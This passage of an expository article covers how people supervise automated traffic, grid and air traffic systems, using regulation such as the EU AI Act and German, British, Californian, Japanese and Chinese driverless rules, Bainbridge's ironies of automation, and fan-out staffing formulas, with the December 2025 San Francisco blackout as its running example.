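# Human supervision of AI in traffic and infrastructure systems

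## What is automated and what supervising it involves

Software already does much of the minute-to-minute work in traffic and infrastructure. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, adaptive signal control continuously adjusts the timing of traffic lights using sensor data, air traffic tools warn controllers of aircraft on converging paths, and grid software adjusts generation as demand changes. A small number of human supervisors watch these systems, which make many decisions at once in many places, and correct or stop them when something goes wrong.

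A power cut at a single junction shows how the work is divided. The traffic lights go dark, and the signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet that normally times them, stops working unless it has a battery. If a sensor in the road surface still has power, it detects the vehicles standing over it, but its data don't show why they are queuing, and it can affect traffic only through the controller.

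Suppose two robotaxis reach an intersection with a dark traffic signal from different sides. Each has sensor data only from its own position, in which the other robotaxi is just another vehicle, and each can change only its own speed and path. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, describes robotaxi software that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes asks a person to confirm the choice. Fortune (2025) reported that driverless vehicles generally stop when their software is uncertain, so a car waiting for confirmation may remain stopped at the intersection.

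The request goes to a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice but does not steer it. The assistant sees what that vehicle's sensors transmit and can confirm the crossing, suggest another route or tell the car to stop. The second robotaxi's request may be on a colleague's screen. In the city's traffic centre, an operator sees that a junction has stopped sending data. The operator can retime signals that still have power and send out a crew. SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* describes how staff of the city's transport agency ran signals from generators during an outage and stayed on site to watch the equipment. The operator would not ordinarily see the robotaxi company's requests or control its cars.

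A police officer at a junction has the best view of the traffic and can wave human drivers through, but cannot tell why a driverless car has stopped or when it will move. The officer may have to contact the company to find out. California now requires a two-way voice link for this purpose, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

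Nobody in this scene sees all of it. The officer doesn't know the cars' internal state, the assistant cannot see the street directly, and the traffic centre has lost its data from the place where it is most needed. A *software agent* is a program that senses and decides within its own part of the system, such as one vehicle's driving system or one junction's signal controller. *Effective behaviour* is what the whole system does on the road or network, rather than what each part reports or what its designers intended. The effective behaviour can be a blocked junction even when both robotaxis follow their design exactly and the assistants answer every request in order.

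### Levels of driving automation and remote roles

What a person still has to do depends on how much of the driving the software does. Engineers and regulators usually describe this with a scale from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, the vehicle engineers' professional body. The scale is based on the *dynamic driving task*, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing the destination.

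At level 2, partial driving automation, software steers and controls speed while the driver constantly watches the road. At level 3, conditional driving automation, software does the entire driving task within set conditions, and a person in the vehicle may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, high driving automation, nobody has to take over, because the software must also handle its own failures and the end of its permitted conditions. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is a level 4 vehicle. The hardware and software that do the whole driving task at level 3 and above form an *automated driving system*. Levels 3 and 4 overlap a little in practice. SAE Update (2021) notes that the current edition allows some automatic fallback at level 3 and some alerts to people in the vehicle at level 4.

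A level 4 vehicle that cannot continue is meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules for driverless vehicles, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The definition concerns one vehicle's risk of crashing. It does not cover obstruction of other traffic, such as buses and fire engines, even though several cars that have each reached a minimal risk condition can together block a street.

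People outside the vehicle can have three different jobs, and loose talk of "remote operators" tends to merge them.

- *Continuous monitoring*: a person follows one or more vehicles throughout their trips and stays ready to step in. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing supposed something of the kind, since they required a link that gave a remote operator the vehicle's location and status.
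- *Remote assistance*: a person supplies information, advice or a revised goal when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, or instructs it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The automated driving system still does the driving.
- *Remote driving*: a person elsewhere performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

When a remote assistant confirms that a car may cross a dark junction, the car's software must still detect and brake for anyone who steps off the kerb. A remote driver takes on that duty through a video link, with whatever delay the link adds. California's adopted rules cover both jobs and, according to the California State Assembly briefing, require people in either to be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop.

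### Approving, watching and waiting for a call

Supervisors also differ in when they act. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar in Germany, includes a lawyer's account of two familiar arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve the system's output. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene.

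Having a person approve every action suits slow decisions, such as whether to take a transmission line out of service for repair, but it cannot work for a city's traffic lights. If a thousand junctions each change their lights every twenty seconds, someone would have to approve fifty changes a second. Letting the system act while a person watches and can intervene removes that bottleneck, but it assumes that the person is paying attention and will notice a wrong change among many right ones.

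Under *management by exception*, the person does other work without monitoring the system, and acts only when the system or an alarm alerts them. The seminar's working group on driverless vehicles described a person who is responsible for a fleet within a defined area but does not monitor it continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to this person but make time-critical decisions themselves. The group described the job as remote and multitasking, since each request interrupts another task. The difficulties it listed were understanding a distant scene from limited information, prioritizing simultaneous requests, and coping with a fluctuating workload. The group wanted the person to receive the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action before taking over.

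This arrangement lets one person serve many vehicles, and engineers call the number of vehicles per person fan-out. It has two weak points. Many requests can arrive at once, as they did in the blackout, and the software sends no request when it fails to detect a problem. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a common false assumption. It warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for passing the decision to a person.

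Real operations mix the three. A robotaxi company may manage its fleet by exception, but when a car requests confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out, the person who responds is in the loop for that manoeuvre. A job's label therefore doesn't reliably show what the person doing it can do.

### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, offer a more useful test. They studied people supervising AI programs that plan and carry out multi-step computing tasks, and concluded that effective oversight has four components:

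- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do;
- sufficient observation of what it is doing;
- meaningful control over its behaviour;
- intervention in time to matter.

Intervention depends on understanding the system and being able to see what it is doing. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the program has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders of the systems they observed tended to provide the buttons but neglect what people need to know and see to use them, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the software has been doing.

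At the dark junction, knowledge means that the remote assistant understands how the driving software handles unlit signals and why it sends a request. Sight means seeing the junction and, ideally, the other cars waiting at it. More data does not necessarily provide sight. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating programs answered one geography question and left a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words. The log was complete, but hardly anyone could have followed it as it grew. A traffic centre that receives every signal change in a city has the same problem on a larger scale.

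Control depends on the organisation as well as the technology. According to the EDPS briefing, operators with the formal power to override a system may hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Of the four needs, time is the one on which traffic differs most from the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied. A biologist who finds a flawed analysis can run it again. The laboratory study supports the claim that the four needs are connected, but it does not establish how many seconds, or how much of a view, a supervisor of moving vehicles needs.

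Langer and colleagues give a slightly different list: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are additions and concern the supervisor's own state. A supervisor who is at the end of a long night shift, or whose employer rewards quick answers over careful ones, might have knowledge, sight, control and time and still let a bad decision through.

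### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation itself erodes these conditions is in *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. These designers still leave operators the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest cases, and operators spend the rest of the shift watching the system.

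Monitoring does not maintain the skills needed in hard cases. Physical control skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator may overcorrect after months of monitoring and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, since people quickly retrieve only what they use often. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

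Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators must therefore rely on alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Above all, designers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Checking its decisions in real time is therefore what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", and the person can judge only whether they look acceptable.

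She still recommended automatic responses to some failures. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the system should shut itself down. Where failures unfold within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she recommended that operators regularly take manual control or practise on simulators. She thought the systems that fail least might need the most spending on training. Operators should also learn general strategies, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

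Bainbridge's analysis applies only partly to a robotaxi fleet. A minimal risk condition is the equivalent of her easy shutdown. It works well for one car on a quiet street but becomes disruptive when many cars use it at once. Her point about lost practice also needs adjusting. She allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience, and so does a remote assistant who answers requests all day, but that work gives the assistant no practice in handling a rare citywide blackout. The half-hour limit on watching matters most for continuous monitoring and for level 2 drivers, and much less for people who wait for calls.

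Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Later writers have still found the argument durable. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to look for ironies that persist. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the safety profession, which tends to treat human variability as a liability although its own training, procedures and automation rarely work without that variability. An officer improvising hand signals at a junction where the lights have failed is an example of useful variability.

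### Kinds of evidence

Testing these claims takes several kinds of evidence. Rules and company statements show whom an organisation has named as supervisor and what it has promised, but they are weak evidence of what happens on a shift. Mathematical models give the limits of what one person could handle if the assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as a longer spell of inactivity before a takeover, though usually in a simulator and over hours rather than years. Records from deployed fleets come from real streets, but companies collect most of them, and reporting rules determine which events appear. Official investigations reconstruct a single failure in detail but do not count the failures that supervisors prevented. Observation and interviews in control rooms reveal the unrecorded work that keeps a system running, but only at a few sites. The most direct test,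 one of the measures Langer and colleagues propose, would compare the same system's performance with and without its human overseers, but this is seldom possible on public roads.

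## Who is made responsible for supervision

Laws, regulations and standards name the people and companies who must supervise automated systems, and some list what a supervisor must be able to do. They don't show whether supervisors fulfill these duties. California now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Before that rule took effect, during the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, Waymo kept a call from the city's emergency services on hold for 53 minutes. Only call records could show whether companies meet the new limit.

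### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The broadest of these texts is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It splits supervision between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to that task must be able to:

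- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The deployer then has to find people to do the supervising. Compliance Kit's guide for companies, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, summarises Article 26(2) as requiring that these people have the competence, training and authority for the job.

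The list covers three of the four needs that Passi and Singh identified (knowledge, sight and control) but leaves out time. Article 14 sets no deadline for a response and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. It requires only that the measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The same article does set a staffing number for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators could evidently have set a number for traffic or power too, but they did not.

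Much therefore depends on the provider's own risk assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 gives overseers these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". On their reading, the assessment determines whether a person must approve an action beforehand, watch it as it happens or review it later. They add that later review is not enough when an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk.

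The stop requirement also means different things in different systems. A city can switch off adaptive signal control and run its junctions on fixed timings, but cutting off the software that balances a power grid may itself cause the failure the supervisor wants to prevent. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. They would leave millisecond load balancing to software, because people are too slow, provided engineers have built in tested limits and fallbacks. They would require human approval for restoring service after a failure, where an error could do serious physical harm.

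*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses *control* for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and *oversight* for governance and for checks that detect failures or lead to their correction. When software acts too fast for anyone to intervene before harm occurs, protection has to come from limits set in advance, and a person at a screen adds little. A grid company could formally meet Article 14 by appointing such a person, but the article leaves it to the risk assessment to determine whether that person's presence changes anything.

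### Why signal software may be covered and cars mostly are not

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. One of the Act's two routes into that class is a list of uses in Annex III. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the list's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

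Signal-control software may or may not count as a safety component. Software that lengthens a green light to shorten a queue manages traffic flow, while a separate device, usually with fixed logic and no AI, prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light together. A provider could therefore argue that the software protects nobody and is not a safety component. That argument is weaker for software that detects a slow pedestrian and holds the cross traffic until the person has reached the kerb. Two cities running similar products could thus have different duties, depending on the purpose for which the provider sells each product.

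The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat road traffic as a separate use case. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, calls the infrastructure entry a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once. Article 14 may therefore not cover every AI-controlled traffic light.

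Cars take the other route, through product law. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that product must need an independent conformity assessment. An automated driving system can meet both conditions and count as high-risk, but Article 14 does not apply to it directly, because for vehicles and aircraft the Act amends older sector laws instead. According to *Chapter XIII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the final provisions, those amendments only oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes further rules under those laws.

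Type approval, the procedure by which authorities certify a vehicle model before sale, already includes a role for a person outside the car. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles calls this person the *remote intervention operator*. The operator is not allowed to drive the vehicle and is therefore a remote assistant in the terms used so far.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq. A European city that installs adaptive signals this year therefore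 has no duty under Article 14 yet.

### National rules for driverless vehicles

National road laws go further than the AI Act in saying who must do what when a car without a driver needs help.

A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act created a role called *technical supervision* (Technische Aufsicht), which the Act defines as a natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and release driving manoeuvres for it. Suppose a lorry has broken down and a driverless shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line. Because the shuttle may not break the traffic rule on its own authority, it must propose possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and send enough data to judge them. The supervisor then decides whether to release one. The shuttle must still refuse a released manoeuvre that would endanger people and enter a minimal risk condition instead, as it must if the radio link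 fails.

The technical supervisor must also deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, respond to reports about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers after a stop. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must ensure that somebody performs these tasks, and a 2022 ordinance requires that person to have a technical qualification. The law describes the handover in more detail than the AI Act does. But nearly every duty begins with a signal from the vehicle, so the arrangement, like management by exception, is weak when the software misses a problem.

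Great Britain assigns supervision to an organisation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes the *authorised self-driving entity*, the company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, from the *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*. The operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle could take over. This duty goes beyond responding to the car's signals, since it also covers faults that the car does not report. Its scope in practice will depend on licensing regulations that the Act leaves ministers to write. The government has planned to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

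In California the duties fall on the manufacturer that holds the permit. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules adopted in April 2026 focus on contact with people at the scene. The 30-second limit applies to the line for first responders. Officials can send an *emergency geofencing* message, an electronic notice that marks an area around a fire or a crash. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area. Police may send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV rules also set qualifications and training for remote staff and give them the power, mentioned earlier, to immobilise a vehicle.

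Japan's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2023, requires a company running a driverless service to obtain a permit and appoint a *specified automated operation supervisor*, who may ride in the vehicle or monitor it remotely. When the automated operation ends, the supervisor must act at once. After a crash, this includes alerting the emergency services and, if the supervisor is remote, sending someone to the scene, because a cone or a casualty may need to be moved by hand.

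China has gone furthest in regulating staffing. Trial guidelines issued by its Ministry of Transport in December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to operate in approved areas with remote safety officers, each of whom may supervise no more than three vehicles.

| Regime | Who must supervise | Stated response time | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People whom the deployer assigns | None | No limit |
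| Germany | A qualified person, arranged by the vehicle's keeper | Without delay once the vehicle signals | No fixed limit |
| Great Britain | A licensed company | A matter for regulations | A matter for regulations |
| California | The manufacturer with the permit | 30 seconds for first responders; two minutes for geofencing | No fixed limit |
| Japan | A supervisor whom the permit holder appoints | At once when automated operation ends | No fixed limit |
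| China (trial guidelines) | A remote safety officer | No figure | Three |

California's two time limits protect first responders but don't set how quickly a company must answer the car itself, so a robotaxi could wait at a dark junction while its company complied with both. China's ratio limits the officer's ordinary workload but doesn't address what happens when all three vehicles call at once, or how quickly the officer must then respond.

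International and US federal law do little to assign responsibility for supervision. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, make a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it in service. It mainly covers vehicles and their makers, and leaves control room staffing to national law. In the United States, federal regulators set vehicle safety standards and collect crash reports, while the states license operation. Senator Edward Markey's inquiry found that no federal standard governs remote assistance.

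### Controllers and supervisors in air traffic control

Air traffic control divides supervision more finely and makes someone responsible for the gaps between the parts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a worked example of a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. The AI in the example forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts flight paths and possible collisions, and recommends routes that avoid them.

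The *front-line controller* is responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace, and for handing aircraft safely to the next sector. Controllers compare the software's predictions with radar, flight strips (the records of individual flights) and pilots' reports. They can accept a recommendation, change it, override it or ask somebody else to verify it. They therefore supervise the software as part of controlling traffic, each time they decide whether to accept a suggestion.

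The *shift supervisor* oversees several sectors at once, monitoring the automated tools and the controllers' workload and looking for conflicts that cross sector boundaries. The supervisor can merge quiet sectors, or split a busy one so that a controller who is becoming overloaded has less airspace to handle. None of the road regimes has an equivalent role. China's limit of three vehicles, for example, stays the same whatever the traffic or weather.

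Gaube and colleagues also describe slower kinds of oversight that support these two roles. Engineers, developers and experienced controllers study logs for recurring errors, and compliance staff can demand evidence or suspend a system. Urgent problems still fall to the people on shift, because aircraft have no equivalent of the minimal risk condition and cannot stop in mid-air while someone works out what the software has done. Many organisations therefore keep a basic backup system that can do just enough to land every aircraft safely.

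Even here, the division of duties between controller and supervisor can be unclear, which Gaube and colleagues list as a risk alongside heavy workload. Their own example gives both roles the authority to disable a malfunctioning tool, but elsewhere assigns decisions about switching systems on and off to supervisors. If a collision-warning tool begins to produce false alerts in two neighbouring sectors, each controller might override it locally and assume that the supervisor will deal with the tool. The researchers devised the example as an illustration and did not take it from control room records, so it shows a plausible allocation of work but not how often that allocation fails.

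Aviation's AI rules are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, which would apply the AI Act's requirements through aviation law. EASA grades AI systems by how much they leave to people: assistance, teaming between a person and an AI system, and advanced automation. The proposal covers the first two grades, in which a controller or pilot still takes part in the task, and leaves advanced automation for later. Most robotaxi supervision would fall into that third grade.

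### No clear duty for the combined effect

In the earlier example of the dark junction, the two robotaxis belong to different companies. Under German rules, each car would have a technical supervisor with power over that car alone. Under British rules, each operator would have to deal with problems on its own journeys. If the city's signal software came under the AI Act, the city would have to assign someone to oversee the signals. All of them could do their jobs properly while a queue grew back to the next junction and trapped an ambulance, because their duties cover a vehicle, a service or a product, and none of them is responsible for the queue.

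Nannini and colleagues find the same structure in EU product law as a whole. The AI Act inherits a method in which a provider assesses a product against its intended purpose before sale. They argue that this method cannot deal well with what they call compound AI systems, in which several software agents from different providers affect one another. An error can pass from one agent to the next, and agents that each comply with the rules can together produce an unsafe result. It may then be hard to tell who failed in their duty. As an example, they cite work on smart grids, which found that feedback loops and shared signals can produce outcomes that nobody could predict from the individual agents.

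The paper by Nannini and colleagues is mostly about programs built on language models that call other software tools, so applying it to junctions and cars extends it beyond its main subject. Its legal point carries over better than its technical detail. The AI Act's duty to manage risk falls on each provider separately, and they found no instrument that explains how to combine the assessments when several providers share responsibility.

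Part of the problem is where people draw the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can document it as two systems, one of which checks the other, or as a single system that includes a person. They call this a management decision with practical consequences. For streets, the law in effect already sets the boundary around each vehicle, each company and each signal product. Anyone who wanted to supervise a junction as a single system would find no permit or product file that describes it as one.

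In England, though, local traffic authorities are responsible for traffic as a whole. The Traffic Management Act 2004 requires them to keep traffic moving on their roads, as far as they reasonably can, and to appoint a *traffic manager* for the purpose. But the traffic manager has no power over the robotaxis. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means, and a traffic manager facing a street full of stopped driverless cars would be close to that position.

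The electricity sector has gone further towards giving whoever is responsible for supervision the authority to act. North American reliability standards make a *reliability coordinator* responsible for the condition of the grid across a wide area and authorise it to instruct the companies that run parts of that grid. Those companies must comply unless an instruction is physically impossible or would breach safety or legal requirements. Air traffic control has shift supervisors and rules for handing aircraft between sectors. The gap between responsibility and authority is therefore mainly a problem in road traffic. Grids and airspace acquired someone in charge of the whole system because an uncoordinated failure there quickly becomes catastrophic, while road traffic has long relied on drivers to sort out a blocked junction among themselves.

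The AI Act has its own partial remedy. Article 72(2) requires a provider's monitoring after sale to cover, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. A supplier of traffic signal software might therefore have to examine how its timings affect robotaxis. But Nannini and colleagues found nothing in the Act that makes suppliers of software tools cooperate when an AI agent selects their tools while running, unless a contract already exists. The signal supplier would have a similar problem because it has no contract with the robotaxi company and no right to its logs.

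A citywide emergency puts the most strain on this arrangement. For large infrastructure failures, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a *human-in-command* mode, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the software must refer a decision to a person. They also observe that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and infrastructure owners. On a road network those are different organisations, so a person in command would first need authority over all of them.

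### Missing measures for judging supervision

Even if a legislator assigned the combined duty to someone, an inspector would need a way to tell whether that person was doing it well, and Nannini and colleagues argue that no accepted method exists. Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with risk. They find no validated way to establish whether oversight meets this requirement when no person sees the intermediate results of a chain of software agents, and no published body of experiments on which to base one.

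The standards now in preparation do not clearly close this gap. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for the AI Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and aim to finish them in the last quarter of 2026. That draft was still confidential at the time of the paper, in April 2026, so the paper's analysis relies on what Article 14 would require the standard to contain. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, was also in draft. It assumes a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, which fits a controller considering a suggested route much better than a city traffic centre.

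Other standards test useful properties of one system at a time. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an automated system, take control of it and verify that it remains controllable. A robotaxi could pass every such test on an empty road, but the result would not show whether forty of them would remain controllable when the same dead traffic lights made them all uncertain.

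One reply is that regulators can measure outcomes without waiting for researchers to agree on a general method. Air traffic control already does much of this. Gaube and colleagues give the number and severity of safety incidents as its primary measure, with late arrivals second. Regulators could likewise require cities to record how long a blocked junction takes to clear, how many buses it delays, and what share of requests from vehicles get an answer in time when many requests arrive at once.

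They would still not show what the remote assistants contributed. If a junction clears in four minutes, the reason may be the assistants, the cars' software or a police officer waving people through. An authority needs to know the assistants' contribution when deciding whether to allow one assistant for every ten vehicles or for every thirty. To find out, it would have to compare staffing levels, using a version of the comparison that Langer and colleagues propose. None of the laws described here requires such a comparison.

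### The case for leaving the duty with the operator

There are good reasons to keep the duty with the company that runs the service. It can see what its vehicles are doing and why, and it can change the software, hire more assistants or withdraw cars before a storm. A public official given the same duty would depend on the company for all of this.

Having a single duty-holder also avoids the risk that each overseer leaves a problem to another. Gaube and colleagues found that this might happen with two formally designated overseers when they applied their template to an AI system for recruitment. Dividing responsibility for one robotaxi among its operator, the city and the police could create the same risk among more parties.

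It also matters whether the duty falls on a company or an employee. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A remote assistant with twenty requests on the screen fits that description, because the employer chose the number of assistants and can pay for more. On this point, the British design, which licenses an organisation, looks sounder than a rule that makes one natural person responsible, although Germany narrows the difference by also giving duties to the vehicle's keeper.

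Many combined effects also arise within a single fleet. If a hundred cars from one company stop because they share the same software and the same cautious rule about dark traffic signals, the company can detect the pattern without coordinating with anyone else. A regulator could cover these cases by applying the existing duty to the whole fleet instead of to each vehicle or journey.

The argument is weaker where the effects extend beyond one company. An operator cannot see a rival's requests for help and does not control the traffic signals. It also loses little when its stopped car delays a bus, so it has less reason to pay for spare staff than the city would like. California's geofencing rule offers a workable division of responsibility for these cases, in which a public official decides that an area must be clear and each company remains responsible for moving its own cars. The official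 needs no access to the companies' software, and the companies cannot dispute who had to act. However, the rule covers only keeping vehicles away from an emergency. Extending it to a blackout would require powers to set priorities between fleets and obtain live data on stopped vehicles, and each company would need enough staff to carry out the instructions when they arrived.

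## How many vehicles one person can serve

Whether a company has enough staff depends largely on how long a vehicle can run before it needs a person and how long that person then takes to deal with it. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers combined these two times in a formula for one operator directing several search robots. The same formula, extended to a pool of people, gives a first estimate of the staff a robotaxi fleet needs. This estimate is a minimum, and a pool that meets it may still be too small because the formula leaves out some delays.

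### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a robot that its user has stopped attending to. It works well for a while, then drifts off course or meets an obstacle, and its performance declines. *Neglect time* is how long the robot takes to fall below the lowest performance the user will accept. *Handling time*, which they call interaction effort, is roughly how long the user needs to bring it back up. From these they work out the share of a person's time that one robot takes:

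attention demand = handling time ÷ (handling time + neglect time)

*Fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate, is 1 divided by that share:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ handling time + 1

Suppose a driverless car runs for ten minutes between requests, and an assistant needs one minute to answer each request. While the first car is running, the assistant can help ten others before the first one needs help again, so one assistant can serve eleven cars, a fan-out of eleven. A person driving a car must attend to it almost constantly, so attention demand and fan-out are both close to 1. This is why a remote driver handles one vehicle at a time, while a remote assistant can handle many.

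*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) shows that having too few remote drivers can leave vehicles unused most of the time. In a simulation with three drivers for every ten vehicles, the drivers were busy 72% of the time, but the vehicles were in use only 14% of the time because each had to wait for a free driver and then for the takeover. Measuring only how busy the drivers were would have made the operation look efficient.

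Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used tolerance of neglect to work out how an operator could spend free time on other tasks or more robots. But a longer neglect time helps only if handling time doesn't grow with it. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the orders would take so long to write that the operator would be worse off.

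The "plus one" in the formula counts the vehicle that is receiving attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood account for the fact that some machines keep working while a person deals with them and others don't. Waymo told California's regulators that a robotaxi that has asked for confirmation at a dark junction stands still until it gets an answer. In the example, one assistant therefore keeps ten cars moving while an eleventh waits for an answer.

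### Waiting and lost awareness

Handling time also depends on the number of vehicles. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows and their situations become more varied. If handling time in the example rises from 60 to 90 seconds, fan-out drops from eleven vehicles to fewer than eight.

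Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found two further delays that the simple formula omits. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added both to the handling time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

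If each vehicle can run unattended for ten minutes, then waits one minute for the operator and takes one minute to handle, one person can serve six vehicles, a fan-out of six. In simulator tests with four drones per operator, waiting time cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, mostly because operators lost awareness of the situation. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with the most automated arrangement, a form of management by exception.

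A third delay occurs when an operator turns from one vehicle to another and needs time to understand what is happening there. Cummings and Mitchell counted this delay as part of handling time because their software could record when someone selected a drone, but not when that person understood its situation. It may take up a large part of the minute for a remote assistant who opens a request from an unfamiliar junction.

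The revised formula relies on waiting time, which itself depends on how many vehicles share the operator's attention, the number the formula is supposed to produce. A wait measured with four drones therefore can't be applied to forty. The formula also exaggerates the loss of capacity by counting a drone's time in the queue as extra handling time, even though the operator is helping another drone during that wait. Time lost because nobody noticed a problem is different, since no vehicle gets help during it. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result only as an upper limit on how many vehicles one person could manage.

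When a robotaxi requests help, the request appears in the assistants' queue, so they don't have to notice the car themselves. Losing awareness of a car matters mainly when its software hasn't detected that the car needs help. For cars that do send requests, a better model calculates the queue from the number of vehicles and assistants.

### A shared pool of assistants

Engineers already had such a model for computers with many users. Each user worked at a terminal for a while, sent the computer a job, and waited for the result. In a robotaxi fleet the roles are reversed. Each car drives for a while, sends a request to a human assistant, and waits for the answer.

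The model needs four numbers:

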